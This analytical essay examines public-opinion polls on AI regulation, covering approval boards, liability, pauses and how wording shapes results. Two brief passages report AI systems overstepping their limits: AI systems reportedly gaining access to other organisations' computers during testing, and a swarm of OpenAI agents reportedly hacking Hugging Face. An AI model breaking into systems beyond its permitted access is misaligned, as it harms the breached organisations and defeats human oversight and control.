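The AI Policy Institute asked the most explicit American question on approval in a January 2025 poll of 1,228 people for Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. *AIPI Toplines* (2025) gives the full wording. Under "safety mandates", developers would have to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models. They could release a model only after a government oversight board had certified that they had "properly accounted for extreme risks", including bioweapons and cyberattacks. Under "no regulation", developers would face no rules, and users would be responsible for any illegal activity. Respondents preferred the mandates to no regulation by 73% to 7%, with 20% unsure.

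The first option describes a strict form of pre-release approval, since a model could not be released until the board had acted. But it combines the board with safety measures, and the only alternative was no regulation at all. Someone who wanted compulsory safety standards but disliked the idea of a board would still have had to choose the first option. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* says that the pollsters presented different approaches. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a consumer advocacy group's list of polls, puts the same 73% under a heading about support for "Required Pre-Approval" and does not mention that respondents were choosing between two options.

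The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 questions allow a rough check on how much the board mattered. They described no regulation and a temporary ban on more powerful systems in almost the same way, but the "guardrails" option included neither a board nor approval. Among people with an opinion, 91% preferred the mandates to no regulation in 2025, and 91% preferred the guardrails in 2026. When the alternative was the ban, 74% preferred the mandates and 76% the guardrails. Most people may accept approval by a board, or they may pay little attention to how a set of rules would work when the alternatives are this stark. The polls were 17 months apart and the later one covered only likely voters, so this comparison could easily miss a small effect of the board.

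An earlier version of the question is harder to interpret. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* describes a June 2024 poll that offered four approaches, ranging from a pause in development to leaving companies free. In that poll, 80% preferred certification by a government board and 24% preferred self-regulation with prosecution for illegal use of a model. The press release says the question forced voters to choose, but these two figures alone total 104%. Respondents must have been able to favour more than one approach, so the 80% is not the share who would choose certification over all the other approaches.

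In Verasight's June 2026 survey, 80% of American adults supported giving the federal government authority to block an AI system "found to pose a risk", including 45% who strongly supported it. This power is weaker than an approval requirement, because a model can go on sale unless officials block it, rather than staying off the market until they approve it. The wording also makes the power easy to support, because it presents the risk as established without specifying how serious it is or who found it. Even so, support was nine points lower than for each of the other two measures in the set, independent review and publishing test results. Some people evidently want the government to know about a dangerous model without being able to stop it. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 65% supported a "formal safety review", but the question left open whether the government could refuse a release.

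### Licences and drug regulators

Pollsters rarely use the word "licence". One exception is a British survey of 2,344 adults that YouGov ran in January 2025 for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports 71% support for "a licensing regime", compared with 82% for mandatory testing by the government's AI Safety Institute and 87% for a "safety regime". The summary omits the question wording, so readers cannot tell who would need a licence or how they could lose it. Support for licensing may be lower because people doubt the policy, or just because the word is less attractive than "safety", which is hard to oppose.

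American pollsters have more often compared AI with medicines, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve before companies can sell them. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked American adults whether a federal agency should regulate AI in a similar way. It estimated that 70% would say yes and 21% no. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question in January 2023 and found a much closer result, with 55% saying yes and 41% no.

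The news may explain part of this gap, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and a widely reported open letter then called for a pause in AI development. The samples also differed. Rethink Priorities recruited 2,444 people from Prolific, an online pool of paid research participants. It used a statistical model to estimate how answers vary with age, education, party and several other characteristics, then applied those estimates to the makeup of the country's population. This method can't correct for other ways in which people who sign up for online studies are unusual.

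The comparison with the FDA does not seem to have raised support much. A September survey of 1,006 adults by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023) asked only about "having a federal agency regulate the use of artificial intelligence". In that survey, 62% were in favour, which is between the two results for an FDA-style regulator, and 38% were opposed. An AI Policy Institute poll from August 2023, listed by Public Citizen, found 56% support for a federal agency. Respondents may also have missed that the comparison implies government approval before release, since the FDA decides whether a drug may go on sale. Someone who wants "regulation like the FDA" could be thinking of inspections or warning labels.

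Questions about a federal agency divided the parties more than the question about an approval board did. In the Vanderbilt survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans were in favour. Sixteen months later, 74% of each party chose the AI Policy Institute's safety mandates. That question left little room for party differences, because hardly anyone wanted no regulation. The timing may also have mattered, since Joe Biden was president during the Vanderbilt survey, while the institute's poll ran from 19 to 21 January 2025, spanning Donald Trump's inauguration.

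### Approval after hearing both sides

The University of Maryland's proposal to require tests of AI that makes important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, is also a form of pre-release approval. The government or a third party it had verified would run the tests, and a program that failed "would not be approved for general use".

In the 2025 survey, respondents first read about AI's benefits, including new medicines and several trillion dollars of economic growth, and said how much they had heard about the technology. They then read about harm that AI programs had already done, such as treating some groups unfairly. They also read that governments can wait until a product has hurt consumers or try to prevent the harm, as drug testing does. After reading the proposal, respondents rated ten arguments for and against it, then gave their own verdict. The Program for Public Consultation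 published every argument with its score. The party columns in the table show the share who found each argument very or somewhat convincing.

| Argument | Convincing | Very convincing | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For: government has a duty to prevent mass harm, as with new drugs | 83% | 39% | 83% | 86% | 74% |
| For: companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | 84% | 40% | 86% | 84% | 79% |
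| For: AI errors have already ruined lives, as when a program wrongly accused thousands of benefit fraud | 84% | 47% | 86% | 84% | 78% |
| For: companies use AI to profit at customers' expense, as in rejecting insurance claims | 82% | 45% | 85% | 83% | 72% |
| For: AI programs treat some groups worse than others | 77% | 33% | 77% | 79% | 69% |
| Against: government should act only on clear evidence of a problem | 60% | 20% | 65% | 57% | 53% |
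| Against: industry can deal with risks faster than government | 64% | 22% | 69% | 60% | 58% |
| Against: companies are already legally liable for harm | 62% | 20% | 66% | 60% | 58% |
| Against: companies that harm customers lose business | 59% | 19% | 66% | 54% | 54% |
| Against: federal officials would build their own bias into the tests | 69% | 25% | 73% | 69% | 59% |

Majorities found all ten arguments convincing, so the share who found an argument very convincing better shows which side was more persuasive. That share ranged from 33% to 47% for the supporting arguments and from 19% to 25% for the opposing ones. Two specific stories of harm, about false fraud accusations and rejected insurance claims, did best. The supporting argument that did worst was the most general one, about bias.

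Republicans found every opposing argument more convincing than Democrats did, yet 84% of them favoured the proposal in the end, compared with 81% of Democrats and 79% of all respondents. Only 63% of independents favoured it, and they had heard less about AI beforehand. A general tendency to agree with survey statements probably does not explain the majority. In the classic wording experiments, people with the least schooling were most inclined to agree, but here support rose with education, from 75% among people with a high school education or less to 93% among those with a postgraduate degree.

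The same respondents also considered whether companies should have to tell the government, on request, what data they used to train such a program and how they obtained it. Among the arguments in favour, 78% found it convincing that tests cannot reveal every fault, and 80% that the government might otherwise never learn of illegally collected data. Among the arguments against, 59% found it convincing that disclosure could leak trade secrets, and 66% that officials who suspect wrongdoing should have to persuade a judge first. Overall, 74% favoured requiring disclosure and 26% opposed it, with support at 77% among Republicans, 76% among Democrats and 61% among independents.

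According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), overall support for testing, auditing and disclosure had barely changed since 2024. Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions on compulsory tests, and the same pattern appeared on the other two measures. The 2024 figures in the table come from the program's first survey.

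| Proposal | All, 2024 | All, 2025 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | 81% | 79% | 76% | 84% | 88% | 81% |
| Audits of programs in use | 77% | 78% | 74% | 82% | 82% | 78% |
| Disclosure of training data on request | 72% | 74% | 67% | 77% | 81% | 76% |

Trump's White House had publicly opposed AI regulation shortly before the 2025 survey, so Republicans were apparently not just following their leaders. They may have been more willing to give powers to an administration they trusted. The sample also changed from registered voters to all adults, which may have contributed.

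The Maryland surveys show that large majorities favour government approval even when they understand the proposal and have just read the best arguments against it. A one-line question could also have found 79% support, but it would not have shown whether people knew that a program could be refused, or whether their support would survive a good objection. The surveys also show which objections might work best for opponents, with distrust of federal officials ranking well ahead of harm to innovation.

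The results are a weaker guide to how a real campaign would go. In a campaign, voters hear arguments from politicians they like or dislike, often hear one side far more than the other, and do not begin with a neutral briefing. The survey's briefing was not entirely neutral either, because it presented drug testing as the model of prevention, which gave the proposal a familiar and popular comparison before the debate began.

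### Whom people trust to regulate

People who want government approval of AI do not necessarily trust the government to carry it out. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten said nobody should regulate it. Industry came first partly because the question split government into three options, which together drew 61%.

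The list did not include independent experts, who were the most popular choice in another poll. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an October survey in which respondents picked the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Of those surveyed, 48% chose experts outside government and the AI industry, 33% chose a new federal agency similar to the FDA, 21% chose AI companies, and 21% chose an international organisation. Another 17% trusted none of the options. In the same survey, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less.

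Other polls also find doubts about both government and companies as regulators of AI. CBS News found that two-thirds of Americans thought government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that people use AI appropriately. In a May 2025 poll by Echelon Insights, which Public Citizen lists, 53% of likely voters trusted state and local leaders more than politicians in Congress to regulate AI. In an August 2023 poll on the same list, 82% did not trust tech executives to regulate themselves. When Verasight asked about the rules that AI companies have proposed for their industry, 43% thought these were mainly meant to benefit the companies and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

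People can distrust the government and still support requiring its approval for AI, because they may distrust companies more. When the Tech Oversight Project's *Nationwide Survey* (2023) asked who should be the driving force behind AI rules, 41% chose Congress and 20% chose technology companies, though the first option described Congress as representing the public interest. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in disputes over safety, 49% chose the government and 16% the companies. Since 80% of the same respondents supported a federal power to block risky systems, at least 31% supported that power but did not say the government should generally have the final say.

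The power to refuse a model may also seem safer than other government powers. A board that wrongly refuses a model delays a product that many people are in no hurry to have, but if nobody can refuse one, the public bears any harm that follows. People who think this way can support government approval even if they consider the officials slow or biased, as many of the Maryland respondents did.

Poll questions can also be about an institution in general or about the people who would run it. In the 2024 Maryland survey, 77% of voters favoured an international agency to inspect large AI projects, yet only 21% of Navigator's respondents named an international organisation among the bodies they trusted most. These figures are not directly comparable, because picking three bodies from a list is bound to produce lower figures than a vote on one of them, and because people can want an institution to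 exist without trusting it most. The AI Policy Institute did not say who would sit on the oversight board it asked about, so respondents could imagine independent experts. A bill would have to specify the members, and support could fall if they were political appointees.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that people in Southeast Asia consistently have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

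### Who should pay for harm

Pollsters have asked much less about liability than about testing, and most of their questions are general. The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports a September 2023 YouGov survey in which 73% of voters said AI companies should be liable for harms from technology they create and 11% said they should not. The harm could be anything from bad advice to a pandemic, and the release mentions no drawback to liability.

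The AI Policy Institute asked more specific questions in February 2024, after a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the Democratic primary. According to its *American Voters Support Liability For Companies That Produce Political Deepfakes*, 84% of 1,103 voters said companies should be liable if people used their models to make fake political content, and 4% disagreed. A smaller majority (70%) favoured legislation to make companies liable for political deepfakes, and 13% opposed it. Two-thirds (66%) said ElevenLabs, whose technology was used for the call, should be liable, and 14% disagreed.

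Support was therefore lower for a law than for the principle, and slightly lower again for holding ElevenLabs liable. However, the press release is inconsistent about the last result. Its opening says more than 80% wanted to hold the company liable, while its list of findings says 66%.

In the same poll, 67% said that if someone uses an AI model to help create a virus, the company that made the model should be liable. The release describes the 13% who disagreed first as people who would hold only the individual liable, and later as people who said the company should not be liable. If the question used the first wording, it would have reminded respondents that the person who made the virus could be held responsible instead.

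In September 2025, Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults to choose between two statements, and it published the full wording. It found that 59% chose the statement that people who suffer from "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" by AI systems should be able to hold "developers and/or deployers" liable for damages. Another 20% chose the statement that Congress should shield AI companies from liability for harm they did not intend, such as when an AI service helps someone make or use "a biological or chemical weapon". The remaining 21% were unsure.

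The question makes protection for companies look very bad by using a weapon of mass destruction as the example and giving no reason for the protection, such as keeping small developers in business. The first statement mentions only faulty advice. Given this wording, it is surprising that the majority for liability was not larger than 75% of people with an opinion, compared with 87% in the general question of 2023. The long and legalistic statements may have put some people off. The phrase "developers and/or deployers" also leaves open which of them should be liable, which matters a great deal in court. If a hospital uses a chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice, the hospital and the company that built the model may each say that the other should pay.

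British polls also show support for liability, but the level varies widely. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, found that a majority of UK adults supported making AI companies legally liable. ControlAI reports 82% support for legal frameworks that hold companies accountable for AI-related harms. YouGov found that 64% of Britons wanted companies to be legally liable for damage caused by their AI, in a poll taken after reports that AI systems had gained access to other organisations' computers during testing. Respondents to the YouGov poll could apparently choose several measures from a list, which tends to produce lower figures than asking about each measure separately. Only 42% chose independent audits before release, which large majorities of Americans support when pollsters ask about them alone.

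YouGov also asked who bore the most responsibility for such incidents. Most respondents (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14% chose individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government and 7% the organisation whose systems were breached. Of these polls, only this one compared several potentially responsible parties, but it did not ask who should pay damages.

| Poll | Who would be liable | For what harm | Cost or objection named | For liability | Against |
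|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | AI companies | Any harm from their technology | None reported | 73% | 11% |
| AI Policy Institute, February 2024 | Companies that make the models | Fake political content | None reported | 84% | 4% |
| AI Policy Institute, February 2024 | AI companies, under a new law | Political deepfakes | None reported | 70% | 13% |
| AI Policy Institute, February 2024 | The company that made the model | A virus created with AI help | None reported | 67% | 13% |
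| ControlAI, UK, January 2025 | Companies | "AI-related harms" | Not published | 82% | Not published |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | Developers, deployers or both | Faulty recommendations | None | 59% | 20% |
| YouGov, Britain | Companies | Damage caused by their AI | None reported | 64% | Not asked |

These results are weak evidence of support for any particular liability law. None of the published wordings covers whether a company should pay when it has taken reasonable care, which is the difference between negligence and strict liability. None mentions that companies might pass the cost on to customers or withdraw useful products to avoid lawsuits. Many respondents probably took "liable" to mean "to blame", and a large company is easy to blame for harm when the question offers nobody else.

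The Maryland surveys suggest that people do not regard liability as a substitute for approval. The argument that tests are unnecessary because companies already face liability convinced 62% of respondents, but at least 41% of respondents both found it convincing and voted for the tests. The responses on deepfakes in political advertising are even clearer. The claim that defamation law already deals with the problem convinced 53%, while the reply that lawsuits take years and rarely succeed convinced 82%, and 80% favoured a ban on such advertisements.

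### Shields from liability

In 2026, Illinois considered a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited lawsuits against AI developers over catastrophes. The protection would have applied only to companies that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and that had published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Such companies could still have been careless, so the bill would in effect have blocked many negligence claims. A rival bill, SB 3261, would, among other things, make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress (Fortune, 2026).

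The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, opposed the liability shield. Scott Wisor of the group said it had asked people in Illinois whether AI companies should be exempt from liability, and that 90% were opposed (Capitol Fax, *It's just a bill*, 2026). A month later OpenAI, which had backed the bill, told the state senate that it did not support the shield (Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026).

As Wisor described it, the poll asked about a general exemption, which SB 3444 did not offer. People who reject a general exemption might still accept a shield for companies that publish safety reports and avoid recklessness, especially if supporters argued that it would encourage openness. They might also oppose the shield more strongly once they learned that it covered mass deaths. To find out, a pollster would have to describe the bill's conditions and the harms it covered, and include an argument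 from each side.

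## Slowing or pausing AI development

A pause would stop all developers of a certain kind of AI at once, whereas approval rules and liability apply to one model or company at a time. It could last for a fixed period or until a condition is met, such as the passage of a safety law. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when FLI published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but the leading companies did not stop. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

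### The open letter and YouGov's experiment

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about the letter. It first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and quoted the signatories' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", which 69% supported and 13% opposed.

That wording gave only one side's case, so YouGov tested it against two alternatives. Between 7 and 11 April, it randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three versions of the question. When the question didn't mention the letter, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it (Rethink Priorities later reported support as 58%). With the original wording, 61% supported a pause and 19% opposed it. The third version added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened enormously beneficial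 research, and 60% supported a pause while 20% opposed it.

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least among the versions it tried. The experiment was too small to support a much stronger conclusion. Each version went to about 333 people, so the margin of error on the difference between any two is about ±7.5 points, even before weighting. The four-point gap between the first two versions could reflect no effect or an effect of ten points. If YouGov had split its much larger first sample in the same way, it could have detected a difference of about two points.

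Support changed more between the two polls, falling from 69% to 61% on identical wording in about a week, which is more than chance would easily explain. But the share of people at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race was 46% in both.

The preceding questions may have affected support for a pause. In the first poll, respondents had just considered whether AI would become more intelligent than people. In the second, they had rated nine possible causes of human extinction, and AI ranked fifth for concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. A pause in AI research may seem less urgent just after a question about nuclear war. By the second poll, the letter was also older news, and the sample excluded noncitizens. YouGov did not randomize any of these differences, so nobody can tell which of them lowered support.

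### What a neutral answer does

Later that month, Rethink Priorities asked about the same letter but tried to put less pressure on people to agree. Its question referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, and it attributed the opposing view to "other technology leaders", who sound more authoritative than YouGov's unnamed critics. It also offered a neutral answer. Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause, 25% would oppose it, 20% would be neutral and 4% would not know.

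A neutral option lowers the headline support figure, as a "not sure" option does. If the undecided respondents in this survey had split between support and opposition in the same proportion as the rest, support would have been 67%.

The neutral answer probably explains only part of the nine-point gap with YouGov's balanced version, though. In that version 20% of respondents took neither side, compared with 24% in the Rethink Priorities survey, and many of those who chose "neutral" would presumably have told YouGov they were "not sure". An extra answer also can't explain why opposition was five points higher in the Rethink Priorities survey, since it can only draw people away from the other answers. The more credible counterargument and differences between the two online samples are likelier causes.

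Support for a pause in the Rethink Priorities survey did not depend much on party, although Democrats favored a federal regulator for AI more than others did. The researchers suggest that people may have pictured companies pausing voluntarily, without government involvement. The question did not specify whether the pause would be voluntary, and neither did YouGov's. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause, but supporters outnumbered opponents in every group the researchers examined.

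The oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause, even though expectations that AI would cause human extinction declined with age. Similarly, in YouGov's second poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In the Rethink Priorities data, people who thought extinction more likely tended to favour a pause once age and other characteristics were taken into account. But older people must have had additional reasons, perhaps a general dislike of the speed of change. Overall, only 31% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good, so at least 20% (51 − 31) supported a pause without expecting AI to be harmful on balance.

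In YouGov's experiment, people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least as likely as the general public to support a pause in AI development. They were also more likely to oppose one, because far fewer of them were unsure.

### A pause until the rules are ready

By 2025, pollsters were asking about pauses without a fixed six-month limit. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 American adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025. The question described a proposal by "some experts" for a temporary pause on systems that "can outperform humans at most tasks", to last "until stronger regulations are in place". 67% supported the pause, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. Two months later, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for FLI, found that just under two-thirds of respondents backed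 an immediate pause until developers could prove their systems safe.

| Poll | What respondents read | Support | Oppose | Neutral or not sure | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | The letter and its fears | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | No context | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | The letter and its fears | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
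| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | The letter and its critics | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Technology leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Experts' proposal, no criticism | 67% | 16% | 17% | 80% |

Verasight asked about a different policy, so the table does not show that support recovered between 2023 and 2025. Its pause covered only AI that could do most things better than people. Such AI sounds more alarming than "some kinds of AI development," and pausing it would not obviously affect the chatbots respondents already used. The pause would also end with stronger regulation, which is popular in itself, so someone who simply wanted Congress to act could easily have said yes.

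That condition could make the proposal much stricter than the letter's six-month pause, because the pause would never end if Congress never passed stronger regulations. The word "temporary" probably kept many respondents from thinking about this, and none of the opposing arguments included this point.

### Stopping or slowing down

In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Forty-seven per cent wanted them to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, also concluded from a separate poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

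Quinnipiac's first option is close to a pause. Like the pause in Verasight's question, it would stop work on powerful systems until a condition was met. Quinnipiac's condition, safety evaluation, sounds at least as reasonable as Verasight's, stronger regulation. Yet 67% supported Verasight's pause and 30% chose Quinnipiac's option.

Both figures can be true of the same public. Some people may prefer that AI companies slow down, with a temporary pause as their second choice and the current pace as their last. They will probably support a pause when a pollster asks only about that, because the alternative is the current pace, but they will choose "slow down" when it is an option.

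Quinnipiac's figures show how many such people there would need to be. Suppose that everyone who chose "stop" would also support a pause in a yes-or-no question, and that nobody in the remaining 23% would. Verasight's 67% would then require another 37 points from the 47% who wanted to slow down, or nearly four in five of them. The 51% in the Rethink Priorities survey would require fewer than half of them. The polls are too far apart in time for this to be an estimate, but it shows that a large majority for a pause doesn't require a large number of people whose first choice is a pause.

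In the AI Policy Institute's three-way comparison, most of the support for a temporary ban also disappeared when respondents could choose regulatory guardrails instead.

Other features of the graded question probably also lowered the share who chose stopping. "Stop" is harsher than "pause", which implies that work will start again. Some people choose an answer because it looks moderate, especially on a subject they have not thought about much, and slowing down looks moderate on a list that begins with stopping altogether.

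How strongly people support a pause in a yes-or-no poll gives some indication of whether they would still choose it if a slowdown were also offered. In Verasight's survey, 36% strongly favoured a pause and 31% somewhat favoured it. The 36% is much closer to Quinnipiac's 30% than the combined 67% is. Many of the lukewarm supporters would probably have preferred a slowdown if Verasight had offered one, though only a survey that put both questions to the same people could confirm this.

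Which format is more useful depends on the decision. A referendum on a pause would resemble the yes-or-no question, since voters could only accept or reject the measure. Legislators drafting a bill have more choices, and answers to the graded question suggest that most of the public would be satisfied with something less than a halt, but they don't show what that would be. A government can order companies to stop training certain models, but to slow them down it would need a mechanism, such as compulsory testing between stages of training or a limit on computing power. Respondents who chose "slow down" could not say which mechanisms they would accept. Many of them might be satisfied with the independent safety standards that most of Quinnipiac's respondents supported.

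News coverage can blur the difference between support for slowing AI development and support for stopping it. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg story, combines the two groups and reports that nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping AI development. This is accurate, but readers could think that a halt had far more support than it did.

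### Is AI moving too fast?

Pollsters have also asked a simpler question, whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. In 2026 polls, about 50% to 71% of respondents said too quickly. Supporters of a slowdown often cite these results, though they don't directly imply any policy. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a pause, or might want better schools and unemployment insurance to help people keep up.

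*The public wants a say in AI development*, a Semafor article (Gold, 2026), reports the lowest figure, from a September poll in which half of 1,502 registered voters thought AI was moving too fast. A new organisation founded by Alex Bores commissioned the poll. Bores had run unsuccessfully for Congress in New York after the AI industry made him one of its main targets.

The highest figure is from an Economist/YouGov poll on 9–11 May, which YouGov (2026) compares with a second poll less than three weeks later. Pew Research Center (2026), AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* and a Fox News poll of registered voters, described in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, came between these two polls. Blue Rose Research also tests political messages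 for Democrats. Its summary describes the 57% in the table as people who say "the world is moving too fast for them to keep up", although the question was about AI.

| Poll (2026) | Respondents | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, among those who chose a pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, apparently 22–25 January | Online panels | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% | 67% |
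| Fox News, 23–26 January | Registered voters | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | few | about 62% |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | Adults, random panel | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | Adults, opt-in panel | 71% | – | 2% | – | – |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | Adults, opt-in panel | 65% | 22% | 1% | about 12% | 74% |
| Gold, September | Registered voters | about 50% | – | – | – | – |
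| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Adults, random panel | 64% | 27% | 8% | about 1% | 65% |

The polls' dates explain little of this range. Pew and AP-NORC both used probability-based panels, and their results are one point apart even though the polls were seven months apart. In between, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and by September Anthropic's chief executive was promising to slow the development of the most advanced models. YouGov's result fell by six points in under three weeks. Ordinary sampling error or a change in the question, which YouGov describes only as "similar", is a more likely explanation than a sudden fall in public concern.

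The type of sample does not explain the range either. Opt-in panels gave results both above and below those from random ones. The two polls of registered voters gave lower figures than most polls of adults, but registered voters are older on average than other adults, and older people are more likely to think AI is moving too fast. In the early May poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over thought so, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*. Limiting a poll to registered voters should, if anything, have raised the figure. Bores's organisation is unlikely to have wanted the lowest figure of the year, so its interests do not explain that result.

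Answer options seem to matter more. Pew offered "not sure", and 16% chose it, while AP-NORC's published answers imply that only about 1% did not pick a pace. "About right" was eight points higher in AP-NORC's survey than in Pew's, and "too slow" was six points higher. "Too fast" was only one point higher, which is unexpected because having fewer undecided respondents would normally raise all three answers.

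People without a firm opinion may therefore choose "too fast" less often than everyone else when they have to pick an answer. If so, the usual method of excluding the unsure, which raises "too fast" from 63% to 75% in Pew's result, would exaggerate concern, and 63% would be a better guide to how many people hold that view. This is one comparison between two pollsters, and opinion could have changed between the polls, so a split-sample experiment with and without "not sure" would be much better evidence.

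The polls also asked about different things. Fox News asked about the use of AI in the United States, which suggests offices and classrooms more than laboratories. AP-NORC asked about its development there, and Pew asked whether AI was advancing too quickly. A March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll result is even easier to confuse with these. A slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, but people can be surprised by the speed of AI and still be pleased about it.

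None of this explains the 14-point gap between the Semafor figure and AP-NORC's in the same month. Random error on samples of 1,502 and 2,140 people could not produce a gap that large, so much of it must come from the wording of the Bores poll or something about its respondents. The other polls are close enough together to support the rough conclusion that around six in ten Americans in 2026 thought AI was moving too fast and very few thought it was moving too slowly.

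That is fewer than the 77% who told Quinnipiac in the same week of September that American companies should slow down or stop. The gap is odd, since people content with the present pace have no obvious reason to want a slower one, but the two surveys offered different answers. Two of Quinnipiac's four options involved restraint, compared with one of AP-NORC's three, and one of Quinnipiac's two mentioned safety as a reason. People who are mildly uneasy can call the pace "about right" in one survey and choose "slow down" in the other.

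The party gap also differs between these polls. In the YouGov survey that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, AP-NORC found 76% and 54%. By then President Trump had come out against a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed him, as partisans often do when a leader takes a side. The change of pollster and the lack of a "not sure" option in the AP-NORC poll could also have widened the gap, particularly if undecided Republicans chose "about right".

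### Whether China would have to stop too

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump opposes slowing AI because he thinks China would gain an advantage. This objection applies if only American companies pause, but it is much weaker against an agreement under which Chinese companies would also stop and each country could check on the other.

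The pause questions of 2023 and 2025 did not distinguish between these proposals. In two of its three versions, YouGov described the letter as calling for a "world-wide" pause, but then asked about a pause on "some kinds of AI development" without specifying whose. Verasight did not mention other countries in its question. Respondents could have imagined a treaty, a law that bound only American companies, or nothing specific. A pollster could ask one random group about an American pause and another about a pause that would begin only if China joined. The difference between the two results would show how much the fear of falling behind affects support.

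Pollsters have more often used China as an argument for speed. In the December 2025 Fox News poll reported by Balara, about eight in ten registered voters wanted a careful approach to developing AI to manage the risks, and two in ten wanted rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The result is less decisive than it looks because the careful option had no stated downside, so a voter could choose it and still assume that the United States would stay ahead.

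The May 2026 survey of Trump voters presented faster development in China as a possible consequence of caution, and support for the cautious option was much lower than in the Fox News result. Some of the difference is due to the narrower group of voters, and the rest may come from mentioning China. The question offered regulation, not a pause, as the alternative to racing, and a full stop would presumably worry these voters more.

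Blue Rose Research asked whether the government should give priority to jobs and benefits for workers displaced by AI, even if this limited company profits, or to incentives to help America outcompete the world. Respondents chose help for workers by 58% to 20%, and Trump voters did so by 50% to 24%. The wording made the competition option hard to choose, because it also allowed companies to profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". The result suggests that beating other countries is not an overriding aim for most people when they think their jobs are at stake, but the poll did not offer a slowdown as a choice.

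When pollsters ask about each priority separately, competing with China gets less support than safety. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Quinnipiac found more support for competing, with 69% agreeing that it was important to stay ahead.

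Quinnipiac's pace question comes closest to testing support for an American slowdown, because Quinnipiac asked only about companies in the United States. At least 46% of respondents (77 + 69 − 100) wanted those companies to slow down or stop and also considered it important to stay ahead of China. They may believe the American lead is large enough to allow a slowdown, or they may never have considered the two aims together. Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how respondents would rank them.

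## Banning superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence would forbid a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. It could leave most of today's products alone, whereas a pause would stop work that companies are already doing. Because respondents have no existing system to picture, pollsters have to describe superintelligence by what it could do. Legislators who draft a ban have the same problem, and they have not always defined superintelligence the way pollsters do.

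### What the ban would cover

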